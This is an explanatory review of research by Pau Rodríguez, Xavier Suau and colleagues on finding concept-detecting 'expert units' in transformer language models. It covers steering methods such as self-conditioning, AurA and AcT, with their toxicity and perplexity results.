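# Pau Rodríguez and Xavier Suau's work on expert units and steering in transformers

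## The researchers, their papers and how they find expert units

An expert unit is a single neuron in a neural network whose activity separates text that contains some concept, such as birds or football, from text that does not. The term, as used here, comes from a line of research at Apple that began in 2020 with language models. It has since grown into a family of methods for activation steering, which means changing the numbers inside a model while it runs in order to change what it writes or draws. Xavier Suau has worked on it from the start. Pau Rodríguez moved to Apple in November 2022, and his name appears on the papers from 2024 onwards. (Expert units have nothing to do with "mixture-of-experts" models, where an expert is a whole sub-network that handles some of the tokens.)

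Researchers had found such neurons before 2020. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues reported a "sentiment neuron" in an older kind of language model, and David Bau and colleagues showed that filters in image networks respond to particular objects that nobody had labelled during training. The Apple group looked for similar neurons in transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and expanded the search from sentiment to well over a thousand concepts.

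### Six papers

*Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) describes how to search for expert units. In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), the same researchers used this search to control the text a model generates. They showed that forcing a few expert units on makes the model write about the concept associated with those units.

Rodríguez first appears as an author on *Whispering Experts* by Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), which introduced AurA, a method that turns down the units linked to toxic language. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* by Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) then presented AcT, which moves whole distributions of activations instead of picking out expert units. LinEAS (2025) learns such changes for all layers together. Most recently, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*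 by Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) introduced DSAS, which varies the strength of a change from token to token.

The table lists where each paper was published. AcT and DSAS appeared there a year after their first preprints. ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS are the main machine learning conferences, and TMLR is a journal.

| Paper | Where it appeared | Suau | Rodríguez |
|---|---|---|---|
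| Suau and colleagues, finding experts | Preprint, 2020 | First author | Not an author |
| Suau and colleagues, self-conditioning | ICML 2022 | First author | Not an author |
| Suau and colleagues, AurA | ICML 2024 | Joint first author, with Pieter Delobelle | Last author |
| Rodríguez and colleagues, AcT | ICLR 2025 | Last author | First author |
| LinEAS | NeurIPS 2025 | Joint first author | Joint first author |
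| Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, DSAS | TMLR 2026 | Second author | Last author |

Rodríguez is absent from the first two rows because, according to his online CV, he was at ServiceNow Research in Montreal until October 2022, working on learning from small amounts of data. Before that, Rodríguez, whose full name is Pau Rodríguez López, wrote his doctoral thesis on image recognition in Barcelona, where he still teaches as an adjunct professor. The CV also lists Alex Ferrando, the first author of DSAS, among the master's students he has supervised. In 2025 he gave an invited talk titled "From Experts to Distributions", which describes the change from the 2022 paper to AcT fairly well. There is little else on record, and the order of names on a paper does not show who had which idea.

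The stated purpose of the work changed over time. In 2020 Suau and colleagues wanted to know why pretrained transformers perform so well, and suspected that expert units were part of the reason. In 2022 Suau and colleagues still said they wanted to learn how language models work, although they also used the units to even out how often a model wrote "he" and "she" after the names of occupations. By 2024 the emphasis had moved to deployment. Suau and colleagues called AurA a step towards deploying language models safely, and Rodríguez and colleagues opened the AcT paper with the reliability, safety and potential misuse of widely deployed models. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also start from the problem of suppressing harmful or biased output, but they stress equally that steering a model on every input makes it worse at tasks that needed no steering.

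In 2022, Suau and colleagues wrote that malicious actors could use their method to produce offensive, inappropriate or untruthful statements, because it is simple and needs no training. A technique that can remove any concept from a model's output can also remove a political one, and in 2024 Suau and colleagues warned that AurA, which suppresses content, could eventually lead to censorship tools. AcT can both add and suppress content, so Rodríguez and colleagues named misinformation and censorship together. The AurA and AcT papers also say that their methods are no excuse for neglecting clean training data. The researchers give these risks only a few sentences in each paper and propose no safeguards in those passages.

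### Units, activations and concepts

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks, each made up of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers for every token. A unit, or neuron, is one position in a layer's list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token in the input.

Most of the early examples come from GPT2-L, a model with 774 million parameters. It has 36 blocks and represents each token with 1,280 numbers. In every block, Suau and colleagues looked at four layers, two in the attention part, where tokens exchange information, and two in the feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Together the four layers output 9 × 1,280 numbers per token, so the whole model has 36 × 9 × 1,280 = 414,720 units to search.

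In this work, a concept is defined by a set of positive sentences that contain it and a set of negative sentences that do not. For the 2020 study, the sentences came from OneSec, a collection in which each sentence has one keyword labeled with its meaning in the dictionary database WordNet. This gave 1,641 concepts, each with 100 to 1,000 positive sentences and 100 to 1,000 negative ones. For 1,344 of them, the "sense" concepts, the negative sentences lack the keyword. The other 297, the "homograph" concepts, are harder because the negative sentences contain the same word with another meaning. A unit for *note* as a reminder, for example, must not activate when the word refers to a musical note.

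Defining concepts by example makes it easy to add a new one, since this only requires collecting sentences. Suau and colleagues mention concepts as abstract as sentiment and as narrow as a national football team. However, the search finds units for whatever distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones, which may not be the intended concept. If every positive example for birds came from a field guide and every negative example came from the news, a unit that responds to field-guide prose would score very well as a unit for birds.

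### The search, step by step

To find the expert units for a concept such as birds, Suau and colleagues feed the model a few hundred sentences about birds and a few hundred about other things. For each sentence, they record the highest activation each unit reaches on any token. Taking the maximum gives each unit one score per sentence, whatever the sentence's length, and lets a single word like "sparrow" count even if the rest is about gardening. They then measure how well each unit's scores alone separate the bird sentences from the others. They don't train anything at this step, because they treat the network as a huge collection of existing classifiers and look for the ones that fit the concept.

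Their measure of fit is average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve. To compute it for one unit, sort the sentences from the highest score to the lowest and walk down the list. At each positive sentence, note the precision so far, which is the share of the sentences up to and including this one that are positive. AP is the mean of those shares:

AP = (1/P) × (precision at the 1st positive + … + precision at the P-th positive),

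where P is the number of positive sentences.

Suppose a unit's responses to four sentences are 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the sentences are labelled positive, negative, positive and negative. The first positive sentence ranks first, where precision is 1/1. The second ranks third, where two of the three sentences so far are positive, so precision is 2/3. The unit's average precision (AP) is the mean of 1 and 2/3, or about 0.83. If the two positive sentences had ranked first and second, AP would have been 1.

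The last step is to rank all the units in the model by AP for the concept. The top-ranked units are the concept's expert units. The researcher chooses how many to use or sets a minimum AP. For a concept with 1,500 sentences, Suau and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes about 37 seconds on a single graphics processor with a version of GPT-2.

A unit that scores sentences at random gets an AP roughly equal to the share of positive sentences, which is about 0.5 when the sets are equal in size and about 0.2 when only a fifth of the sentences are positive. In 2024 Suau and colleagues therefore switched to AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the share of positives, and they found that AUROC behaves much like AP for picking experts. In the example above, the unit puts three of the four positive-negative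 pairs in the right order (only 2 against 4 is wrong), so its AUROC is 0.75.

Both measures give high scores only to units that respond more strongly when the concept is present, so an expert unit is by construction one whose response rises with its concept. If the labels are reversed so that the two positive sentences have the lowest responses, the unit still separates positive from negative sentences perfectly, but its AP is 0.42 and its AUROC is 0, so it isn't selected as an expert.

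Among 414,720 candidates, some weak experts may have scored well by luck, but luck does not explain the strong ones. With a hundred positive and a hundred negative sentences, the luckiest of 400,000 units scoring at random would get an AUROC of about 0.7, far below what the best units achieve.

### What the search found in 2020

Suau and colleagues ran the search on ten models with 66 million to 774 million parameters: three versions each of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two of BERT, and one each of DistilBERT and XLM. All are very small by today's standards, and several were built to fill in or classify text rather than continue it.

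Most sense concepts had a very good expert, and in RoBERTa-L, the larger RoBERTa, nearly all had at least one unit with an AP above 0.90. With the threshold at 0.95, the median sense concept had only 7 expert units out of 221,184, and most had fewer than 50. The best scores for homographs were much lower and varied widely, and many homograph concepts had no single unit that detected them well. Suau and colleagues suggested that these might need a set of units working together, which they had not tried.

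The experts were also unevenly spread through the network. In GPT2-L, early layers held more concepts than late ones, and within a block the feed-forward layer that expands the list of numbers held about 3.5 times as many as the corresponding attention layer. The two layers that shrink the lists back down held very few. RoBERTa-L showed a similar pattern, with a gentler decline from early to late layers. Homograph concepts hardly appeared in the first blocks, which makes sense because telling one meaning of *lead* from another takes context that the first blocks have barely begun to incorporate.

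The preprint's boldest claim was that a model's performance on language tests is closely related to its concept expertise, the percentage of concepts it has acquired. A model counts as having acquired a concept if at least one of its units reaches a certain AP. RoBERTa-L scored 12.9%, and the larger BERT, with nearly as many parameters, scored 7.2%. Suau and colleagues compared concept expertise with published results on GLUE and SQuAD, two standard test suites for language understanding and question answering. The average r² was 0.833, compared with 0.408 for model size. The squared correlation r² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. If the result held up, researchers could rank models by concept expertise without first training them on each test.

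I would not lean on it, one is tempted to write, and the reasons are easy to give.

That correlation is based on at most five models per test, and only four for SQuAD, because the others had no published scores. It excludes all three versions of GPT-2. The AP thresholds that define "acquired" (0.997 for senses, 0.985 for homographs) are also the ones that maximize the correlation. When Suau and colleagues split the tests at random into two groups, the thresholds barely changed, but both groups used the same few models. On SQuAD, model size predicted the scores slightly better than concept expertise did. The 2020 result is suggestive, but confirming it would require many more models.

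### Neurons with several meanings

A standard objection to work on single neurons is that neurons respond to more than one subject. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Adam Scherlis and colleagues for the claim that individual neurons often encode several distinct features, a property called polysemanticity. If the best bird unit also responds to, say, legal boilerplate, then calling it a bird expert is misleading, and forcing it on may also produce text unrelated to birds.

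The search does little to guard against this. AP measures only how a unit behaves on the sentences in the two sets, so a second meaning that never comes up in the negative sentences does not affect the score.

The 2020 preprint contained evidence that concepts share units. For each concept, Suau and colleagues took the top 1% of units by AP. They then computed the overlap between pairs of concepts by dividing the number of units in both sets by the number in either. In RoBERTa-L, *chair* in the sense of furniture had an overlap of 0.458 with *table* and 0.361 with *bed*. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.005. *Chair* in the sense of a professorship overlapped with different concepts, including *fellow* and *director*. So concepts can share many units, but at least in these examples, the ones that do are related in meaning. However, the top 1% is more than 2,200 units,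 and most of them have a far lower AP than the handful above 0.95.

In *ExpertLens*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), another group at Apple, tested more systematically whether expert units reflect how people organise concepts. They used the expert search to find the neurons for concepts such as "cat", then used those neurons to compare the model's organisation of concepts with human representations inferred from behavioural data. The model's organisation matched the human one about as closely as people's match one another's. Expert units also matched the human representations more closely than word and sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that standard tools use to represent meaning. The results were stable across models and datasets.

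This rules out the strongest version of the objection, that expert units are a jumble of unrelated meanings. If they were, the relations among them should not match human judgement at all, let alone as closely as humans agree with each other. But the finding concerns the pattern that many expert units form together. A single unit may still have an unrelated second meaning, which averages out in comparisons of whole groups but has an effect when one intervenes on that unit alone.

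Researchers usually deal with mixed meanings by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. They hope that each feature will mean one thing. In the journal version of their paper, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) report that expert units matched human representations significantly better than such features did, even though finding expert units requires no training. In one comparison across 90 sparse autoencoders, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found no clear relation between how interpretable the features were and how much they gained in steering (rank correlation −0.07, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.07).

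There is also the opposite difficulty, that one concept can be spread over many units. Suau and colleagues conceded in 2022 that picking the top units one by one treats them as independent, and they thought abstract concepts such as poetry or a formal style might require studying units jointly.

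## Forcing expert units on and turning them down

A unit that detects text about birds may play no part in generating it. Testing this means changing the unit's value while the model generates text and seeing whether the text changes. In 2022 Suau and colleagues did this by forcing expert units on, a method they called self-conditioning.

### Forcing a concept in

They started from the "product of experts", an idea Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1999. (Hinton's experts are factors in a product and have nothing to do with neurons.) Let x be a piece of text, and let y = c mean that the text contains the concept c. Then

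p(x | y = c) ∝ p(y = c | x) p(x).

The left side is the probability of the text x given that it must contain the concept. On the right, the first factor is how likely x is to contain the concept, and the second is how likely x is as ordinary language. A good sentence about birds scores high on both, while "bird bird bird" scores very high on the first but very low on the second.

Earlier methods took the first factor from outside the language model. FUDGE trains a second network to predict whether a topic will come up later in the text. PPLM adjusts the model's internal state using an external classifier or, in its PPLM-BoW version, a list of words. Suau and colleagues hypothesised that a pretrained language model already contains p(y = c | x) in its expert units. This hypothesis needs support from experiments, because the formula is a rule of probability that holds wherever the first factor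 comes from.

The researchers call the intervention do(c, k), in notation borrowed from Judea Pearl's work on causality. They take the top k expert units for concept c and average each unit's responses to the positive sentences. While the model generates text, they fix each unit's output at its average for every token. In the worked example above, the unit's responses to the two positive sentences were 5 and 2, so they would fix its output at 3.5. The rest of the network then computes as if the concept had just appeared in the text.

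The only setting is k. Raising it strengthens the concept and eventually wrecks the language. Suau and colleagues showed this with GPT2-L, the concept *bird* and the opening "Once upon a time":

| Units forced on | What the model wrote about |
|---|---|
| 0 | A friend who taught high school English |
| 40 | Treasures worth a fortune, and a horse |
| 60 | An invasion of house sparrows |
| 80 | Ancestors who rode on "chicken-like air wings" |
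| 200 | A few broken phrases, then "bird" over and over |

Even 200 units are only 0.048% of those searched. The useful range here lies somewhere between 40 and 200 units and differs between concepts. Some concepts seem to have no useful range. For one sense of *work*, whose best unit had an average precision of only 0.85, forcing 40 units on did not make the concept appear in the text, and by 100 the model was repeating "work" in capitals. These are single samples, so we can't tell from them how often the method succeeds or fails.

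### The gender-parity test

Suau and colleagues used pronouns to measure the effect of the intervention. They combined 61 occupations with 17 sentence openings to get 1,037 contexts, such as "The nurse said that". GPT2-M, with 345 million parameters, continued each context 100 times at each strength of intervention. The researchers forced on the experts for *woman* or for *man* and looked for the parity point, the strength at which the model was as likely to write "she" or "her" as "he" or "his".

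The median parity point was 15 units for *woman* and about 4 for *man*. They checked the quality of the text at that point by measuring its perplexity (lower is better) with the original GPT model.

| Method | Median perplexity at parity, *woman* | Median perplexity at parity, *man* |
|---|---|---|
| Self-conditioning | 69.50 | 64.62 |
| FUDGE | 85.40 | 83.29 |
| PPLM-BoW | 288.19 | 262.48 |

FUDGE also tended to reach parity by writing the words "woman" or "man". In contexts that needed strong conditioning, it did so with a probability above 0.9, whereas self-conditioning left that probability close to its original level. However, both rival methods ran with their default settings and a one-word list, and Suau and colleagues acknowledged that a richer list might help those methods. The comparison is good evidence that a handful of units can produce parity without making the model write those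 words much more often, but it is weaker evidence that the other methods can't.

The more a model leaned towards one gender for an occupation, the more units it took to reach parity (r = −0.81 for *woman* and 0.65 for *man*). Only 16 contexts needed more than 20 units for *man*, and 15 of them were about nurses. Equal pronouns are a narrow kind of fairness, though. One sentence that Suau and colleagues give as a success uses "she" for a warrior but still stereotypes women: "The warrior desired that she may be able to bear children".

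They also checked whether the ranking matters, using one context about a nurse and one about a doctor. The top 30 units raised the probability of the less expected pronoun more than any other group of 30, and the effect generally weakened further down the ranking. It rose again for units 121–150 in one context and 91–120 in the other. They suggested that either the ranking misses some good experts or the rise results from treating units as independent.

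### Why removing a concept was harder

In 2022 Suau and colleagues reported, in a short remark without numbers, that setting experts to zero did not remove a concept, even if forcing them on introduces it.

The asymmetry may arise because adding a concept takes only one strong signal that later layers respond to, while keeping it out requires blocking every route by which the model could produce it, and networks often have spare routes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a case in which researchers knocked out one attention layer of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, during factual recall, and another attention layer increased its effect and made up for part of the loss. That experiment concerned whole layers and factual recall, so it only suggests what might happen with single neurons and toxic language.

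In 2024 Suau and colleagues quantified the problem, using toxicity as the concept. They measured it with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings. The model continues each of 5,000 openings 25 times, and a classifier labels each continuation as toxic or not. The toxicity score is the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. This measure is demanding because one toxic continuation counts as much as 25. To check for damage to the model, they also measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text.

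On MPT-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing a small number of toxicity experts reduced toxicity slightly, by a factor of 1.1 at the best choice of k. When more than about 2,000 units were zeroed, which amounts to deleting part of the model, both perplexity and toxicity went up.

The researchers then tried multiplying the experts' activations by a constant between 0 and 1. Some of the signal still gets through, so the model tolerates changes to more units. With a constant of 0.5 and a well-chosen k, toxicity fell by a factor of 2.3 and perplexity rose by 0.92. Damping randomly chosen units by the same amount raised perplexity but left toxicity almost unchanged, which shows that the units that detect toxic text also help produce it.

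Damping still treats a neuron as if it represented only one concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares damping a neuron at all times with damping it only when its activation falls in the range associated with the target concept. Across 14 classes of text, the second approach did less harm to the model's performance on the other classes, which is consistent with neurons representing several concepts.

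### AurA

Constant damping left two settings to tune for every model, the number of units and the constant. AurA, short for "AUROC adaptation", gets rid of both. It acts on every unit whose AUROC for toxicity is above 0.5 and multiplies its activation by

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5).

A perfect detector gets α = 0, which reduces its responses to zero, and a unit no better than guessing gets α = 1, which leaves its responses unchanged. The unit in the worked example has an AUROC of 0.75, so α = 0.5, and its responses of 5, 4, 2 and 1 become 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5. In the models Suau and colleagues studied, the lowest α was roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so AurA did not reduce any unit's responses to zero.

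The graded factor lets AurA act on so many units. When the researchers zeroed every unit above 0.5 in MPT-7B, or damped them all by the same constant, perplexity rose above 1,000. AurA raised it by 0.34 and cut toxicity by a factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the factor of 2.3 they got from constant damping after searching over both settings.

AurA adds no computation at run time. A linear layer computes z = Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The m-th row of W and the m-th entry of b produce the m-th unit's output, so multiplying both by α multiplies that output by α. A developer can make this change once, save the new weights and run the model as usual.

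To find the experts, Suau and colleagues used 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Jigsaw, a dataset of Wikipedia comments. They looked only in the linear layers outside attention. The table shows their results for seven models with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters. For zeroing, they searched for the k that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by less than 2.

| Model | Toxicity before | After zeroing | After AurA | Perplexity change, zeroing | Perplexity change, AurA |
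|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 38.2% | 34.8% (1.1×) | 28.9% (1.3×) | −0.17 | −0.96 |
| Falcon-7B | 38.2% | 34.6% (1.1×) | 18.0% (2.1×) | −0.01 | +0.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 39.5% | 38.9% (1.0×) | 24.3% (1.6×) | −0.01 | +0.24 |
| MPT-7B | 33.3% | 29.0% (1.1×) | 18.7% (1.8×) | +0.06 | +0.34 |
| MPT-30B | 39.2% | 34.1% (1.1×) | 24.0% (1.6×) | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.9% | 13.1% (2.9×) | 21.8% (1.7×) | +1.94 | +1.98 |
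| Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 10.3% (3.7×) | 17.3% (2.2×) | +0.54 | +0.72 |

AurA reduced toxicity in all seven models, but mostly after non-toxic openings. In Falcon-7B, toxicity fell by a factor of 3.3 after non-toxic openings and only 1.4 after toxic ones. The model still produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the toxic openings.

### Where plain zeroing did better

Zeroing cut toxicity more than AurA on Mistral-7B and Llama 2, and it raised perplexity slightly less on both. Suau and colleagues replied that zeroing needs a separate search for k on each model, while AurA needs none. They added that zeroing lowered Llama 2's average score on five tests of common sense and general knowledge by about four points, while AurA left it almost unchanged. They also pointed to the two models' use of SwiGLU, a type of feed-forward layer in which one set of units controls how much of another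 set gets through, but left the question of how it interacts with expert units to future work.

The reply about tuning is fair. The one about lost ability holds for Llama 2 but barely for Mistral-7B, where zeroing lowered the average by only 0.4 points. Zeroing did lower Mistral-7B's score on TriviaQA, a quiz of factual questions, by 6.5 points, against 2.6 for AurA. Still, zeroing would have worked better on Mistral-7B for anyone willing to run the search. The architecture point is an open question rather than a defence, and it matters more now because newer open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3 also have gated layers.

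### What AurA costs

Perplexity on Wikipedia barely changed, but Falcon-7B's score on TriviaQA fell by 15.5 points. The researchers found that AurA made answers wordier, so "The Orioles come from Baltimore" was marked wrong where "Baltimore" was expected. After they allowed for this, the score was still down by about nine points. The average over the five tests fell by only about two points, partly because Falcon-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, rose by more than five.

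Human judges also found that AurA made text less toxic but less coherent. Suau and colleagues had each of the seven models continue 100 openings, with and without AurA, and five annotators compared each pair. On average, annotators found the AurA version less toxic in 35% of cases and the original less toxic in 14%. They found the AurA version less coherent in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, they found the original more coherent half the time.

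The researchers also combined AurA with written instructions, using a version of Falcon-7B trained to follow them. Instructions to be polite and harmless reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average. AurA alone reduced it by a factor of 2.20, and the two together by 2.35, so the polite instructions added little. Hostile instructions raised toxicity by a factor of 1.58, and AurA then halved it, usually to below the model's original level. AurA failed against a few instructions that asked the model to be unethical or foolish. Suau and colleagues suggested that the Jigsaw comments they had used to define toxicity may not cover those ideas.

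### Beyond toxicity

Suau and colleagues tested AurA only on toxic language, but expected it to work for any concept that a set of sentences can represent. Later results from other groups have been mixed.

In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) applied AurA's formula to models that take images and text. They identified experts using paired toxic and non-toxic answers about images, and intervened only in layers where image and text inputs have already merged. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 45.0% to 4.5%. They replaced AurA's fixed cut-off of 0.5 with an adjustable threshold, which brings back a setting that AurA had removed.

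Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) reproduced the reduction in toxicity in *CANS*, where they used AurA as a baseline for their own method. With the original Jigsaw data, AurA reduced the toxicity score from 37.3% to 21.7% on Llama 2 7B, the same factor of 1.7 that its inventors had found. On Qwen3-4B, a newer model, it reduced the score from 19.2% to 10.8%.

AurA did badly on other behaviours. Wu and colleagues used it to try to make Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B refuse harmful requests, and the success rate of such requests fell from about 15% to zero. But the models' average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following also fell, from 69% to 12% for Llama 3 and from 74% to 14% for Qwen3, so they may have stopped helping with harmful requests only because they had lost most of their general ability. AurA had almost no effect on false answers.

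The collapse probably happens because safe and unsafe answers differ in so many ways that a large number of units respond differently to them. AurA would then damp all those units heavily, with no setting to reduce the effect. In the AcT paper, Rodríguez and colleagues similarly criticized AurA's conditioning as fixed and uncontrollable. AurA also damps the same units by the same amount on every input, harmless or not. Its inventors guessed that intervening only when necessary would preserve more of the model's abilities, an idea that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues later took up.

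A further weakness of AurA is that it pulls every value towards zero, even if zero is far from the unit's usual value on harmless text. Rodríguez and colleagues pointed out that the interventions of 2022 and 2024 are both special cases of a linear map, ωa + β, where a is the original activation. Forcing a unit on sets ω to 0 and β to the unit's average value when the concept is present. AurA sets ω to α and β to 0. Suppose a unit averages −4 on harmless text and −1 on toxic text. With α = 0.5, these averages become −2 and −0.5, so the toxic average moves further from the original harmless average of −4.

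## Moving whole activation distributions with AcT

Like AurA's pull towards zero, other steering methods can take a unit away from its usual values. Most other methods of the time added a constant to each activation, often the difference between the unit's average on text with the wanted behaviour and its average on text without it. This corrects the average but doesn't change the spread. If a unit varies widely on toxic text and narrowly on harmless text, many shifted values fall outside the unit's range on harmless text, and later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. Fixing the unit at one value, as self-conditioning does, removes the spread.

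Rodríguez and colleagues designed AcT, short for "activation transport", to correct the average and spread of activations together. They showed that units in Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, have different spreads on toxic and non-toxic sentences. The conference version of the paper lists Rodríguez and Suau as equal contributors. Marco Cuturi, a co-author, also co-wrote a textbook on computing optimal transport, the branch of mathematics AcT uses.

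### Matching values by rank

AcT needs a set of source sentences that show the behaviour to move away from and a set of target sentences that show the behaviour to move towards. The sentences do not have to come in pairs. The model reads both sets, and the researchers average each unit's activation over the tokens in each sentence, whereas AurA took the maximum. Every unit then has a list of source values and a list of target values, each with a few hundred entries.

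A transport map is a function that moves the source values so that they follow the target distribution. Many functions would do this, and optimal transport looks for the one that moves the values at the lowest total cost, for example the smallest sum of squared distances. For a single unit the answer is simple: send each source value to the target value of equal rank. The lowest goes to the lowest, the median to the median and the highest to the highest. In symbols,

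T*(a) = Q(F(a)),

where F(a) is the share of source values at or below a, and Q turns that share back into a target value.

Storing F and Q for every unit would take too much memory, so Rodríguez and colleagues replaced the exact map with a straight line, T(a) = ωa + β. They call this version Linear-AcT. To fit it, sort both lists, pair the values by rank and apply least squares:

ω = Σ ã₍ᵢ₎b̃₍ᵢ₎ / Σ ã₍ᵢ₎², β = m_b − ωm_a.

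Here m_a and m_b are the source and target averages, and ã₍ᵢ₎ and b̃₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th sorted values with those averages subtracted.

Take source values 1, 2, 3 and target values 0, 0.5, 1. The averages are 2 and 0.5, so the centred lists are −1, 0, 1 and −0.5, 0, 0.5. That gives ω = 1/2 = 0.5 and β = 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. The map sends 1, 2, 3 to 0, 0.5, 1, exactly the target. A mean shift subtracts 1.5 from everything and gives −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, which overshoots the target at both ends. (The preprint has Σb̃₍ᵢ₎² in the denominator by mistake. In this example, that would make ω equal to 2 and spread the values out instead of drawing them together.)

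A linear map can reproduce the target distribution exactly only if the two distributions have the same shape apart from their position and width. Rodríguez and colleagues found that most activation distributions have a single peak, which makes a linear map a reasonable choice. A unit whose distribution has two peaks might need a nonlinear map, but they left that case out.

### Strength, range and the order of layers

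The strength λ says how far to move each value along the way to its destination:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a).

At λ = 0 the activation stays the same, and at λ = 1 it moves all the way to its target value. In the example, the source value 3 moves to 1 at full strength and to 2 at half strength. Mean-shift methods usually have a strength setting too, but it multiplies the added constant and has no natural upper limit, so users have to search for a good value.

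A few hundred sentences give little information about extreme activation values, so when removing a concept, Rodríguez and colleagues apply the map only to activations between the lowest and highest source values and leave the rest unchanged. When adding a concept, they apply it to all activations. In a test on Gemma2-2B, they tried ranges from the middle fifth of the source values to no limit. The full observed range reduced toxicity most while keeping the rise in perplexity below 1.

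This restriction can treat nearly equal values very differently. In the example, 3 becomes 1, while 3.1 stays at 3.1. The range also comes from sentence averages, which vary less than the activations on single tokens. A developer can merge a straight-line map into the model's weights, as with AurA, so that it adds no computation at run time. The restricted map is no longer a straight line because it leaves some values unchanged, so it needs a check at run time, though this takes little computation compared with the rest of the model.

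Changing one layer changes the input to the next. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore fit the first layer's maps, run the sentences through the model again with those maps in place, fit the second layer's maps, and so on. This lowered toxicity only slightly compared with fitting all layers at once. On Gemma2-2B, toxicity was 0.56% instead of 0.65%, and results varied by about 0.2 points between runs. On Llama3-8B, it was 1.35% instead of 1.38%.

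Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, criticise maps of this kind for ignoring how a change passes through the model. Fitting the maps in layer order partly answers this criticism. Each map accounts for the changes made in earlier layers, but not for how later layers will process its output.

### Older methods as special cases

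Mean-shift methods, self-conditioning and AurA also have the form ωa + β. The table shows each method applied to the example. For AurA, the source values count as the toxic ones, which gives the unit an AUROC of 0.94.

| Method | ω | β | Units it changes | 1, 2, 3 become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-conditioning | 0 | Target average | The top experts | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| AurA | 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) | 0 | Those with AUROC above 0.5 | 0.11, 0.22, 0.33 |
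| Mean shift | 1 | Target average minus source average | All in the chosen layers | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 |
| Linear-AcT | Fitted | Fitted | All in the chosen layers | 0, 0.5, 1 |

AcT unifies the older methods in form only. Nobody derived them from a transport problem. The AcT formula would give ω = 0 only if every target value were the same, and it gives a pure mean shift when the source and target distributions differ only in position. Still, comparing the methods in this form makes it easy to see which feature of the target each one ignores.

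AcT, in the last row, does not use expert units. It computes no AP or AUROC and does not rank units. On Gemma2-2B, it fits a map for each of the 2,304 units in each of 52 normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of other layers to a standard size. That makes 119,808 units, and the two numbers for each, ω and β, take up less than a megabyte in total. If a unit behaves similarly on both sets, ω is near 1 and β is near 0, so the map barely changes its activation.

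Someone still has to choose which layers to steer. Rodríguez and colleagues got their best toxicity results from the normalisation layers that follow attention and feed-forward layers in Gemma2-2B, and from attention layers in Llama3-8B. Using Llama3-8B's feed-forward layers instead reduced toxicity less and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 3.4 points, compared with 0.8 for the attention layers.

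### Toxicity

For the toxicity test, Rodríguez and colleagues had each model continue 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and counted the toxic continuations. The percentages are much lower than in the AurA paper, where an opening was counted if even one of its 25 continuations was toxic. They compared AcT with AurA and with ITI-c, a method by Kenneth Li and colleagues that trains a classifier to separate the two sets and shifts activations across the boundary. Mean-AcT is a plain mean shift with AcT's strength setting.

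| Model and method | Toxic continuations | Reduction | Perplexity change | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma2-2B**, unchanged | 4.17% | | | |
| AurA | 2.12% | 2.0× | +0.21 | −0.1 |
| ITI-c | 0.74% | 5.6× | +0.92 | −0.5 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 7.7× | +0.23 | −1.5 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 7.5× | +0.81 | −1.8 |
| **Llama3-8B**, unchanged | 5.80% | | | |
| AurA | 1.90% | 3.1× | +0.45 | +0.2 |
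| ITI-c | 1.60% | 3.6× | +0.42 | −0.6 |
| Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 4.2× | +0.49 | −0.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 4.3× | +0.49 | −0.8 |

Both versions of AcT reduced toxicity clearly more than AurA did, but they also reduced general knowledge more, especially on Gemma2-2B. They worked best at λ = 1 on both models, whereas ITI-c needed a λ of 8 on one and 3 on the other.

The reduction factors depend on which model judges toxicity. The table uses a trained toxicity classifier. When the researchers asked an instruction-following version of Llama3-8B to label the same continuations, Linear-AcT reduced toxicity by 3.2× on Gemma2-2B and 2.2× on Llama3-8B, compared with 1.5× and 1.8× for AurA. Linear-AcT still did better on both models, but by a much smaller margin than with the classifier.

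The main difficulty for AcT is its comparison with a simple mean shift. AcT is meant to do better by matching the spread of activations as well as their average, but on toxicity this gained nothing. On Gemma2-2B it did slightly more harm, as the mean shift raised perplexity less and lowered MMLU scores less. If constant shifts damage a model by pushing activations out of their normal range, the mean shift should have done more harm than AcT.

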